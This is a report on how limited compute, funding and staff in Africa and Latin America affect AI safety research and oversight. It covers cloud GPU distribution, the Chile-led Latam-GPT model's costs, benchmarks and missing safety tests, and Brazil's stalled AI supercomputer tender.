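# Limited Computing Power and Funding for AI in Africa and Latin America: Effects on Safety Research and Oversight

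## Where the computing power, money and researchers are

Africa and Latin America have about a quarter of the world's people and, on a 2026 estimate, about 3% of the computing power used to run artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in the United States and China build most of the AI systems that people in the two regions use, and much of the hardware that runs those systems is abroad. Since 2024, universities, companies and governments in both regions have tried to gain some control over AI. They have built a Latin American language model, sought chips, tested foreign systems in African languages and clinics, and joined international safety tests.

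The shortage of computing power and funding affects both safety research, which studies how AI systems fail and how to prevent it, and oversight, the ability of a regulator or another outsider to check a system and act on the result. For example, a health ministry that buys a chatbot for its clinics would want to know how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hausa or Quechua. Testing this requires people, computing power and money, whether or not the chatbot's owner helps.

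### What building, using and testing a model require

People in the field call processing power "compute". Most of it comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first designed to draw images. They suit AI because they do many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia sells the great majority of them. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, and it is the usual unit for planning a project or pricing a rental.

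To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images or sound through it and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until it predicts the data well. This is expensive for a leading model, which needs thousands of GPUs working together for weeks or months. *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital trends, cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on extra data, such as a few thousand medical questions in Swahili. One GPU can fine-tune a small model in a day or so. Inference means running a finished model to get answers. Each answer costs very little, but serving a million users a day is expensive.

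Few people in either region can train a large model from scratch, so it matters how they access other people's models. Some owners publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it, and the owner has no practical way to take it back. Other owners keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). Users send questions and receive answers but can't see what happens in between, and the owner can close their accounts or retire the model at any time.

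The cost of evaluating (testing) a model depends heavily on the kind of access the tester has. Testing through an API requires hardly any chips. The tester pays for queries and for people who can write good questions and judge the answers, and those people may be hard to find for a low-resource language (one with little digital text or speech). With an open-weight model, the tester has to supply the GPUs but can examine the model's internal activity, try to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, and rerun the same version a year later. A lack of chips therefore limits training the most, in-depth testing of open-weight models less, and testing through an API very little. A country with almost no GPUs could still do a fair amount of oversight if it had the staff and the access.

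### Where the machines are

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) is the standard map of where GPUs are available through public cloud computing, in which companies rent out their machines to any paying customer. It covers the six largest providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Each provider divides its business into "cloud regions", clusters of linked data centres near a particular city, and customers choose a region from a list. In October 2023 the researchers used these lists to record which Nvidia GPUs each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, 30 of which had at least one region with GPUs.

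They then sorted countries by the best chip available in each. The "Compute North" is the seventeen countries, including the United States and China, that had the H100 (Nvidia's top chip of 2023) or the A100 (from 2020), which suit the training of models. The "Compute South" is the thirteen countries that had nothing better than the V100, a 2017 chip that is too slow for serious training but adequate for inference. All other countries are in the "Compute Desert", where the six companies have no GPUs.

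Six of the thirteen Compute South countries are in Africa or Latin America: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Peru and South Africa. Neither has a country in the Compute North. South Africa was the only African country with a cloud region, so the rest of the continent is in the Compute Desert. Lehdonvirta and colleagues count five GPU-equipped cloud regions in Latin America, but their country table adds up to six, including two in Mexico. At the time, only nine cloud regions worldwide offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

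The classes reflect political leverage as much as technology, because a state can inspect data centres on its own soil. A Compute North country could require developers to certify their data and algorithms before a training run starts there, while a Compute South country could at least control which finished systems run on local machines. A poor country in the Desert can do neither. The researchers acknowledge that the owner's nationality also matters, which weakens this argument. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American law enforcement can demand data from American companies wherever the data is stored, so an American-owned data centre in Brazil may be subject to the laws of both countries.

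The method counts regions and chip types, not the number of chips, so a region with fifty GPUs scores the same as one with fifty thousand. It also leaves out private clusters, government supercomputers and Google's own AI chips. Providers keep chip quantities secret, but the ten experts the team interviewed generally agreed that American regions had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. Counting the chips would therefore probably show a wider gap.

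The interviews also suggest that the gap will last. Training does not have to happen near the customer, so a developer in Bogotá can train a model in Virginia with little disadvantage. Inference works better close to users, because a long delay makes a voice assistant annoying to use. Cloud companies therefore have a reason to spread older chips around the world and keep the best ones together. Because compute trades easily across borders, the World Bank advises poor countries to check that a domestic data centre would have enough customers and power before paying for one.

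The Oxford team repeated the exercise for the end of 2024, adding three European providers to make nine. Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur described the results in a 2025 *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald reprinted. Only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and Africa and South America had almost none. American companies ran 87 of these centres (close to two-thirds), Chinese companies ran 39 and European companies ran six.

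The number of hubs in a region does not show its share of compute. *How to bridge the global AI divide* (Brookings, 2026) puts the combined share of Africa and Latin America at 3%, but gives neither a source for the number nor a definition of capacity. *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (Okonji, 2026) reports an estimate by Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics that Africa has roughly 0.2% of AI compute. Zibi also estimated that all of Africa's working data centres, including those not used for AI, have a combined capacity of 500 to 600 megawatts. Developers elsewhere now build single sites of a gigawatt. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, so subtracting one from the other does not give a reliable share for Latin America.

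Estimates are firmer for the countries and companies with the most computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. By its count of chip purchases, five American companies owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025.

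Countries in the two regions differ so much that evidence from one may tell us very little about another. By the World Bank's count, Brazil had nine of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2025. Argentina and Morocco also made the list that year, but sub-Saharan Africa had none. Brazil and Mexico together bought a third of the cloud services that American companies sold to developing countries. In 2026, allAfrica reported that Kenya had 19 working data centres, while the Democratic Republic of Congo, with about twice as many people, had four. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) groups Brazil with India and the Gulf states as countries trying to set their own technological and regulatory course, and places most African Union members among countries that mainly want AI for development.

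### What scarcity means for a buyer

Suppose a small laboratory in Nairobi wants to fine-tune a speech model. It can buy a GPU or rent one.

GPUs are expensive relative to average income in several African countries. In *Bridging the new digital divide*, the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, puts the price of a GPU at 75% of annual economic output per head in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. The figure for South Africa is 22%, according to a TechAfrica News (2024) report on the association's research. The GSMA does not name the chip, but the price suggests a gaming card, since Kenyan output per head is around $2,000 and 75% of that is about $1,500. The World Bank puts Nvidia's leading data-centre chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each, or fifteen to twenty years of average Kenyan income. Countries such as Ethiopia also charge high import taxes.

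Renting avoids the upfront cost but has other problems. In May 2026, renting an H100 cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa and $7.32 on average worldwide, according to figures from the price tracker Signwl reported by allAfrica. The GSMA had earlier described compute prices as broadly similar across regions, so either the gap has opened since or the two organisations measured different things. At Signwl's prices, $1,000 a month buys about two and a half hours a day in Africa, compared with four and a half at the world average.

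Paying for cloud computing is also difficult, because providers mostly charge in dollars and want an international bank card. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) cites World Bank survey data from 2021 in which an average of 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card. Most people there pay by mobile money, which the big cloud platforms barely support. When the Nigerian naira or the Ghanaian cedi falls against the dollar, the same GPU-hour costs more in local currency. Distance also adds delay, with a median round trip to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud of 74 to 84 milliseconds from Africa, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. This hardly matters for a long training run, but moving the data can be slow. Staff at Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a model for African languages, do much of their work in the morning while American programmers sleep,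 because the connection is faster then.

Electricity limits what anyone can build locally. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*. Kenya has a better grid than most but still lost a large project partly over power. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, a company from Abu Dhabi, announced a data centre on the country's geothermal fields that would start at 100 megawatts and grow to a gigawatt. Sandy Okoth of the government's investment agency said that it would have taken more than half the country's power. By Okoth's own figures, a gigawatt is closer to a third of what Kenya produces, still a very large share for one customer. Okoth said the main obstacle was the state guarantees that G42 reportedly wanted, which would have left Kenyan taxpayers liable.

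The best-known figure on computing power in Africa is that only 5% of the continent's AI practitioners have the compute they need. It comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), which draws on usage data rather than a survey and covers 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an online network for African AI talent. About 1% had GPUs on their own premises and 4% rented them, mostly on budgets of around $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits. Members of an online network are not a representative sample of a continent's researchers, and they probably include many students who didn't need a GPU at the time. Lee founded Zindi, and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which works on schemes to bring GPUs to Africa, so both had a reason to publicise the shortage. These limitations don't disprove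 the shortage, but the figure describes one network before November 2024, and later writers repeat it as if it were current.

In *Africa's AI moment*, Tsado and Miller (2025) put Africa's unmet demand for model training at 7 million GPU-hours over three years, which about 270 GPUs could supply if they ran continuously. They also report that the African company Cassava plans to install 12,000 GPUs, and that many African data centre operators have under-used racks. So either the estimate leaves out most of the demand, such as inference and large companies, or the constraint is price and payment rather than the number of chips on the continent. Tsado and Miller lean towards price, and describe a circle in which high prices keep use low and low use keeps prices high.

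Donors can either give out cloud credits, which are free hours on a company's computers for a limited time, or pay for GPUs in Africa. Tsado and Lee estimate that $1 million in credits would support ten start-ups for two years, at five hours a day each. The same money spent on local machines would support 15 start-ups for five years, at ten hours a day each. This comparison assumes that the machines stay busy and the power stays on, and both are in doubt.

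### Money and people

The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University figures cited by Cai and Guan. The Chinese figure excludes state money, so it understates the country's total investment in AI.

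The available figures for the two regions are for individual commitments, not regional totals. Brazil has pledged about $4 billion for AI projects, including a large supercomputer, and Cassava's programme of five African data centres comes to about $500 million. Even though both run over several years, together they come to under 1% of what the American companies will spend in one year. In April 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa urged African governments to raise more money by borrowing, collecting more tax and drawing on pension and sovereign wealth funds (Shore Africa, *UN urges Africa to borrow, boost revenue to fund AI infrastructure gap*, 2026). Borrowing is the weak part of that advice, because lenders charge African infrastructure projects a premium that Tsado and Miller argue is unjustified given the projects' low default rates.

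Figures on researchers who leave are even poorer. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, but the estimate is worldwide and gives no separate rate for Africa or Latin America. The evidence for these regions is anecdotal. Nicolás Wolovick, who runs one of Argentina's most advanced AI computing centres in a converted room full of ageing chips at the National University of Córdoba, told the *New York Times* that the best students there regularly leave for the United States or Europe, where they can get GPUs.

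Wolovick's account suggests that a shortage of chips causes a shortage of people. The World Bank's explanation is that much of the knowledge needed to use scarce hardware well is tacit and learned on the job. A country without large clusters will train few engineers who can run one. Okolo and Raji also point to salaries, since foreign companies can pay far more than public universities. If pay is the main cause, a new supercomputer will keep some doctoral students in the country only until they graduate.

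### What a safety institute costs, and what can be missing

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, sometimes before release, and develops testing methods. Britain set up the first in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government gave the team that became the institute an initial £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than a hundred technical staff. Kenya belongs to the international network of such bodies but has nothing on that scale.

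Tsado and Miller estimate that Africa's unmet demand for training compute over three years is 7 million GPU-hours. Renting that much at the African price of May 2026 would cost about $95 million. The British grant, one country's first payment to one testing body, was worth more than $120 million, enough to cover the whole gap.

A project in Africa or Latin America can stall for lack of compute, money, staff or authority. These shortages affect one another, so it is easy to blame the wrong one. Money buys GPU-hours only if the buyer can pay in dollars and has reliable electricity. Having GPUs may help a project keep its staff, and the GPUs sit idle without staff to run them. One way to find the bottleneck is to imagine supplying one missing thing and leaving the rest unchanged. Compute was the bottleneck if another million GPU-hours would have let a team finish its model, while staff was the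 bottleneck if the team had GPUs that nobody could run.

Money does less to fix a lack of authority than it does to fix the other shortages. Authority in testing includes design authority, which is the power to decide what a test covers, how to score it and how to analyse the results, and infrastructure authority, which is control of the compute, data, funding and model access the test needs. A team can write every question in a benchmark and still depend on an American company for the credits to run it. For a regulator, authority also means the legal power to demand documents or access from a company and to penalise a refusal. Without that power, even a regulator with a thousand GPUs could test only the models whose owners chose to publish them.

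## Latam-GPT: a regional language model built for $550,000

Latam-GPT is a large language model for Latin America and the Caribbean. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) presented it in Santiago on 10 February 2026, with President Gabriel Boric in attendance, and released the weights on 1 June. The project received $550,000 in direct funding, mostly from CAF, the region's development bank, and from CENIA's own resources, according to Diario Financiero's *Esta semana debuta LatamGPT, el primer modelo de lenguaje creado en Chile* (2026). That is about half a percent of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. CENIA kept the cost low by taking Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta had already trained, and training it a little longer on text from the region.

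### The text and the money

Spanish makes up about 4% of the text used to train large models and Portuguese about 2%, according to estimates in El Español's *Latam GPT se hace realidad* (2026). Omar Florez, a Peruvian engineer who spent over a decade at American technology companies, led the team that trained Latam-GPT. These small shares matter, according to *Latam GPT* (2026), his slides for a talk in Lima, because names, dishes and slang from the region appear so rarely in general web text that a model has little chance to learn them. The remedy was to find text in which such words are common.

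CENIA began the project in October 2023, and its staff went "door to door" asking universities, libraries, ministries and foundations for material. They hoped for 100 gigabytes and got more than 900, according to a case study in *ILIA 2025* (2025), an AI index that CEPAL, the United Nations economic commission for the region, presents with CENIA. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* lists court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia among the material. By 2025 the partners had supplied about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and web and other text brought the total to 4.5 trillion.

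The team trained on only a small part of this, about 297 billion tokens according to the model card (the technical description that developers publish with a model). The text covers 20 places: Brazil, Puerto Rico and all the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. More than 60 institutions in 15 countries took part in the project, so some of the text presumably came from places with no partner.

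Some press reports gave Latam-GPT's size as 50 billion parameters. The model card, the case study and Florez's slides all give 70 billion, the same as the Llama model it is built on.

The case study describes an investment of "close to $3 million", more than five times the $550,000 given at launch. The launch figure covers cash for the model and leaves out computing time, which Amazon Web Services donated as cloud credits through the Data Observatory, a Chilean foundation. The larger figure probably adds salaries and donated services, but the case study has no breakdown. Neither figure is wrong, but "built for $550,000" makes the project sound cheaper than it was.

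### Training from nothing and continuing from Llama

A developer who trains a model from scratch first chooses its size and structure, then sets up a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed list. The model's weights start out as random numbers. During training, the computer predicts the next token in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of repetitions, the model can write fluently and has learned much of what was in the text. The developer then fine-tunes it on example conversations so that it follows instructions, and usually trains it further to refuse dangerous requests.

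Continued pre-training skips most of this. The developer downloads a finished model and resumes training it on new text. The CENIA team trained Llama on a general mix of about 240 billion tokens, then on a higher-quality mix of about 60 billion with many questions and answers. The team then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions in Spanish, Portuguese and English.

Building on Llama saves a lot of money, but the developer inherits several of Meta's decisions. One is the vocabulary. Developers can add tokens, but most keep the original list. A list drawn up mainly for English and other major languages splits a Quechua sentence into many small fragments, which makes it slower and more expensive to process. Another is the training data, which shapes what the model knows. Meta trained Llama on more than 15 trillion tokens, which it has not published, and the regional text is only about 2%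 of Latam-GPT's total training data. Soto told Diario Financiero that the idea was to train almost exclusively on Latin American data. That is true of CENIA's stage of the training but very misleading about the finished model.

The model is also covered by Meta's licence, which lets most organisations use Llama 3.1 free of charge if they credit it and put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they build from it. CENIA's model is therefore officially named Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0.

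Florez's slides show why the budget required continuing from Llama instead of training a model from scratch. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, a modest amount of text for that size, would therefore take 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Florez estimated that this would take 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips 39 days and cost $1.2 million. Continuing from Llama with 300 billion tokens takes 1.26 × 10²³ operations, which Florez estimated would take six days and cost $360,000.

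Even the cheap version of training from scratch would have cost more than twice the whole cash budget, and that estimate is optimistic. To finish in 39 days, each chip would have to sustain about 1.95 petaflops (1.95 quadrillion operations a second). That is almost exactly the top speed Nvidia advertises for the H200 in 16-bit arithmetic, which depends on a shortcut that ordinary training doesn't use. Real training runs reach perhaps a quarter of that speed. At that rate, training would take about five months and cost nearly $5 million at the same rental price, and the model would still have been trained on less than a seventh of the text used for Llama.

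A bigger budget might not have changed the decision to build on an existing model. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a family of models for Southeast Asian languages that also continued from existing models, two from Nvidia. A free model already trained on trillions of tokens is hard to beat on price at almost any budget. Spain's ALIA, by contrast, is a 40-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 9.37 trillion tokens and released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *ALIA-40b Model Card*. Its developers had access to one of Europe's largest public supercomputers, and Chile has nothing comparable.

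### Amazon's cloud and the machine in Arica

The team trained the first version on H200 chips in Amazon's cloud and did some of the other computing in Santiago. The Data Observatory cleaned and sorted more than a billion documents. Amazon also contributed engineering work on the set-up, which Rafael Mattje, a technology manager at Amazon Web Services, said in La Opinión's *Lanzan Latam-GPT* (2026) had cut the training time from 25 days to nine. Florez estimated that the computing would have cost $360,000, two-thirds of the project's cash, so the project probably could not have happened without the donation.

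CENIA wants to train later versions in Chile, where the University of Tarapacá, in the northern city of Arica, is planning a computing centre with 96 H200 chips in 12 servers. bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) put the cost at $4.5 million, Diario Financiero at about $5 million and some other accounts at $10 million. The best figure comes from the university's vice-rector, Patricio Zapata, who gave a cost of about 5,200 million pesos, or roughly $6 million at the time, in El Mostrador's *Nuestro centro de supercómputo será el más grande del país* (2026). The lower dollar figures may cover only the computers.

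The machine is not running. According to the 2025 case study, it was due within months. In January 2026 the university was still seeking a builder for the site, which it hoped to open in June. On 6 December, Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro* (2026), a radio programme, still described it as a project to install a centre.

When the machine opens, its 96 chips will be enough to repeat the Latam-GPT run in a few weeks. Training a model of that size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, a modest amount, would occupy the whole machine for around seven months, and other researchers will want to use it too. The El Mostrador article also mentions a projected saving of more than $60 million over five years compared with renting, which looks too high. Ninety-six chips running nonstop for five years would supply 4.2 million GPU-hours, so renting would have to cost the university more than $14 per GPU-hour,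 about twice the world average for an H100 in May 2026.

Another American sponsor, Microsoft, agreed on 29 October 2026 to give the project $250,000 in credits for its cloud service, Azure. The credits are worth nearly half the original cash budget, and CENIA must use them by February 2027. The model now runs on Azure, according to CNN Chile's *Microsoft se suma a Latam GPT con US$ 250.000 en créditos* (2026).

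### How well it works

CENIA released the weights without any test scores. The most useful numbers come from an outsider, the researcher Vladimir Araujo, who has published on continued training and co-written research with Soto. His *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (2026) compares Latam-GPT with three other open-weight models: Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 70B, and two newer, much smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. All the questions were in Spanish.

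| Test, with number of questions | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, regional knowledge (104,847) | 39.5% | 37.6% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| Trueque, regional knowledge (500) | 54.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| MMLU-ProX, academic subjects (11,759) | 45.8% | 61.5% | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| MGSM, school mathematics (250) | 78.8% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 86.8% |

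CENIA wrote both regional tests. It generated CHOCLO's questions automatically from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and collected Trueque's from people who used the project's trial chatbot. Human reviewers checked the Trueque questions. Another AI model graded the answers on both tests.

Latam-GPT leads on CHOCLO. Its lead over Llama is less than two percentage points, a small gain for three years of work, but the benchmark has more than 100,000 questions, so the lead is not due to chance. On Trueque, Latam-GPT beats Llama by 13 questions out of 500, which could easily be chance, and Gemma beats both by a wide margin with fewer than half as many parameters. Araujo ran almost every test once and switched off the step-by-step reasoning in Gemma and Qwen, so these newer models may be further ahead than the table shows.

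The loss on academic subjects is much larger than the gain on regional ones. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new text overwrites some of what the model's weights encoded before. Araujo couldn't prove this, because CENIA has not released the version from before the fine-tuning stage. Florez's slides supply some of the missing evidence, showing a fall from 73% to 63% on MMLU, a standard test of academic subjects, during continued training. The slides also show experiments with two common ways of limiting forgetting, making smaller adjustments to the weights and mixing scientific text back in. If Araujo's numbers are right, these didn't fully work.

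In La Tercera's *LatamGPT*, CENIA's general manager, Rodrigo Durán, conceded that the model is behind on complex reasoning but said that it answers more accurately and makes up less on Latin American culture, literature or public policy. Araujo's results support a modest version of that claim when the model is compared with Llama, but contradict it when the comparison is with Gemma on Trueque. Nobody has yet published a test on public policy, the subject governments would care about most.

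General models can be less accurate on questions about Latin American culture than on questions about Spanish culture. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) describes a set of cultural questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini got roughly 80% right for Spanish-speaking Latin America and 85 to 88% for Spain. The researchers also tested PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, which did no better than medium-sized general models.

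### Safety testing

CENIA published no safety results with Latam-GPT. Its ethics team checked the training text for bias, offensive content and personal data, which is useful but reveals little about how the finished model behaves. The model card warns against using the model in health, education, finance, justice or public safety without extra controls, and leaves evaluation and filters to product developers. A technical report was due "soon".

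One reason to want those tests is that CENIA's model did not inherit Meta's safety training. Meta publishes Llama 3.1 in two versions, a raw one and one trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and CENIA started from the raw one. Florez's plan had a final alignment stage, in which people or another model choose between pairs of answers and training steers the model towards the preferred ones. The model card lists only continued pre-training and instruction fine-tuning, which is what "SFT" in the model's name refers to. The fine-tuning examples may have included some refusals, but a municipality that puts the model behind a chatbot can't assume that it will refuse a request for, say, instructions for making a weapon.

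A basic test would not have strained the budget. The model needs about 140 gigabytes of GPU memory, which two H100s can supply, and renting two for a week costs about $2,500 at the May 2026 world average price. The harder part is writing good test questions in Spanish and Portuguese and finding people to judge the answers, so staff time, or the priority CENIA gave to the task, limited testing more than computing power did. Because the weights are public, a university or regulator anywhere could run the tests without CENIA's permission.

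### Who uses it

Public evidence suggests that very few people use Latam-GPT. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page showed 891 downloads, and a user had reported a fault that made the model repeat one word in a loop. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one download can serve a whole ministry, but a popular open-weight model gets hundreds of thousands a month. The 2025 case study counted 15 Chilean municipal projects that used the model "directly or indirectly", but did not say how many had reached the public. NPLA's *Lohnt sich der Traum von einer lateinamerikanischen KI?* (2026), a German translation of an article by the Paraguayan outlet El Surti, found more scepticism than optimism by June.

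Use is low partly by design, because CENIA lacks the hardware to serve millions of people and instead released a base model for others to build on. But few municipalities have two spare H100s to run it, and one that rents GPUs could run Gemma on less hardware. The October agreement with Microsoft provides for case studies in education, health and public services, which suggests that CENIA still needs examples of the model in use.

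### Was it worth doing?

The best argument for Latam-GPT is the text its staff collected. Much of it was in archives that no company had copied, and the institutions agreed to share it. But *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026), a second post by Araujo, suggests that the region should concentrate on curating data, since any model could then look up the relevant passages before answering. That would be cheaper and wouldn't damage the model's other abilities. A library in Lima may be more willing to open its archive for a Latin American model than for a data set with no particular purpose. Araujo's point still seems stronger, because a better free model will replace Latam-GPT within a year or two, while the text will keep its value. The proposal depends on CENIA publishing the text, which it promised in the model card without giving a date.

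Supporters also say the project trained people to do this work. More than a hundred professionals took part, and Boric said at the launch that the project would bring greater scientific specialisation to the region. Few employers in Latin America let engineers run a job across 128 or more chips. The project probably built skills, but Amazon did part of the engineering, and CENIA has not reported how many people can now do it alone or how many have stayed.

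Public ownership, as usually argued, is the supporters' weakest argument. Durán told La Tercera that an open model lets governments trace where its answers come from, but for 98% of the training text, only Meta could do that. Controlling a copy still has some value, because a ministry can run the model on its own machines without sending citizens' questions abroad.

Critics say a $550,000 project cannot match companies that spend billions. CENIA agrees, and Soto says Latam-GPT was never meant to compete with ChatGPT on difficult questions. But Gemma, which is also free to download, scored 13 points higher on one of CENIA's own regional tests. A model that isn't the best overall needs a clear lead in something, and Latam-GPT's lead on obscure regional facts is small.

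The other objection is that the project depends on big technology companies. Eugenio Herrera-Berg, a CENIA engineer, admitted to El Surti that defining the project against these companies while relying on their help was a contradiction, and said that later versions would do without Amazon's cloud. Four months later the project was running on Microsoft's cloud. *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?* (Levy Daniel, 2026) describes a more modest goal, "strategic interdependence", in which a country relies on others but chooses deliberately where. By that standard the reliance on Llama is tolerable, since CENIA can keep its copy for good and switch to another open-weight model for the next version. The main weakness is the reliance on cloud credits, which expire in February 2027, while the machine in Arica has no opening date.

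CENIA is preparing a second version with Indigenous languages. Quechua is confirmed, and researchers at the University of São Paulo are choosing between two Brazilian languages, Nheengatu and Bororo, according to Exame's *Nheengatu ou Bororo* (2026). A regional project has the clearest advantage here, because foreign companies have little commercial reason to collect text in a language with a few thousand speakers.

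## Brazil's planned AI supercomputers

Brazil's government wants thousands of chips, compared with 96 at the computing centre planned for Arica. On 20 August 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced two AI supercomputers with a combined budget of about R$2.3 billion ($444 million), according to Ayres (2026) of Reuters. One would be in Macaíba, near Natal in the north-east, and would probably use Nvidia chips. The Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek would help to build the other in Rio de Janeiro. Ten weeks later the foundation in charge of buying the Macaíba machine suspended the tender, so it will probably not choose a supplier before 2027.

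### From the plan to the tender

In March 2024, President Lula asked the National Council for Science and Technology for a national AI plan, and a working group drafted one in four months. The final version, the science ministry's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (MCTI, 2025), projects R$23 billion in spending by 2028 from loans, public funds and private partners. Its aims include advanced computing facilities and Portuguese language models trained on Brazilian data. In slides for Congress in August 2025, Siqueira, a ministry official, listed R$3 billion for infrastructure and promised one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers.

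In October 2025 the government still planned a single machine with 5,000 GPUs at the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) in the state of Rio de Janeiro (Exame, 2026). By August 2026 it had split the project into the Macaíba machine, the Rio machine and a programme to design chips. Petrópolis, where the laboratory has its headquarters, had competed for the main machine, and São Paulo had shown interest. The government said it chose the north-east to reduce regional inequality and use the area's wind power (Vilela, 2026).

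The announced speed is 7,200 petaflops in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Scientific simulations mostly need the more exact 64-bit format, FP64, while AI training can use 16 bits or even 8 (FP8), which is much faster. Brazil's most powerful existing supercomputer, Santos Dumont, runs at 27 petaflops, almost certainly measured in FP64, since the science minister, Santos (2025), placed it among the world's top 100 and the standard ranking uses FP64. A chip such as the H100 is 15 to 30 times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, so the new machine would be more like ten to twenty times as fast as Santos Dumont, rather than the 267 times obtained by dividing the two figures.

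The government also expects the machine to be among the ten most powerful in the world for AI. That can't be right if private clusters are included, because the machine would draw about 4 megawatts, compared with a gigawatt for the largest private sites.

FACC, a foundation that supports the laboratory, is the buyer, and Finep, the federal agency that funds research, is providing the money. Staff of both the foundation and the laboratory signed the specifications, FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026), the day before Lula's announcement. The estimated price of R$959 million (about $185 million) covers the chips, 50 petabytes of storage, installation and five years of support. FACC would pay a third on signing the contract, a third after final acceptance and the rest a year later.

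These specifications do not include the 7,200-petaflop figure, and FACC set no minimum speed. Bidders must report results on MLPerf, a standard set of tests for AI hardware, and FACC scores each bid against the best one. This is a sensible way to buy a computer, because advertised peak speeds are poor predictors of real performance, but no supplier has to deliver the speed Lula announced.

The power limit also raises doubts about the announced speed. FACC allows 3 megawatts for the equipment. An H100 does about one petaflop in FP16, or two with sparsity, a shortcut Nvidia counts in its advertised speeds. Reaching 7,200 petaflops without sparsity would take about 7,300 H100s, which would draw 5 megawatts on their own. So either the supplier would have to use newer, more efficient chips, or the government counted sparsity and training would run at about half the announced speed.

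### The suspension

FACC postponed the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November 2026. In the meantime, it changed the scoring rules, according to Queiroz (2026) in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*. The technical score originally counted for 70% of the result and price for 30%. An erratum kept the technical share, gave 20% to production in Brazil and cut price to 10%.

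On 29 October FACC stopped the process. It cancelled the November session and ordered that the technical specifications be consolidated, according to *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (Queiroz, 2026). When FACC republishes the tender, bidders will again have the full 35 working days to prepare their offers. It gave no date for republication, and there was no news of it by early December.

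Queiroz's comparison of the documents found several inconsistencies that still need to be resolved. The draft contract sets the winner's performance guarantee at 5% of the price, while the specifications set it at 10%, a difference of about R$48 million. Some formulas still give price a weight of 30%. The erratum gives the combined weight of the first six technical criteria as 80% of the technical score, but they add up to 75%. It describes the papers that prove local production without making clear how they earn points. FACC's specifications also have oddities, such as a software list that includes "self-aware" AI, which no supplier could deliver or test.

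Errors like these give a losing bidder grounds to challenge the result. Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, faced a similar challenge over a separate project, a national AI platform to be built with the company MeetKai. After they signed a contract in July 2026, the technology company Wide Labs complained to the federal audit court that MeetKai had not properly proved its technical capacity. The court confirmed a suspension of the contract on 30 September and lifted the suspension only in early December, according to Correio Braziliense's *TCU libera parceria entre Serpro e MeetKai para criar platafora IA Soberana* (2026). Correcting the documents before anyone bids is probably faster than defending them afterwards.

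Even so, the delay is long. If FACC had a new version ready on 7 December, bids would be due in late January 2027, and it might sign a contract in March. The specifications allow the supplier up to 520 days to deliver, so the machine could reach Macaíba as late as August 2028. The government had promised to have it running by the end of 2027. The winner may well be quicker, because bidders who need more than 360 days lose all their points for delivery time. There isn't much room for another delay, because the funding agreement with Finep ends in August 2030 and the last payment is due a year after final acceptance.

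### What the election changed

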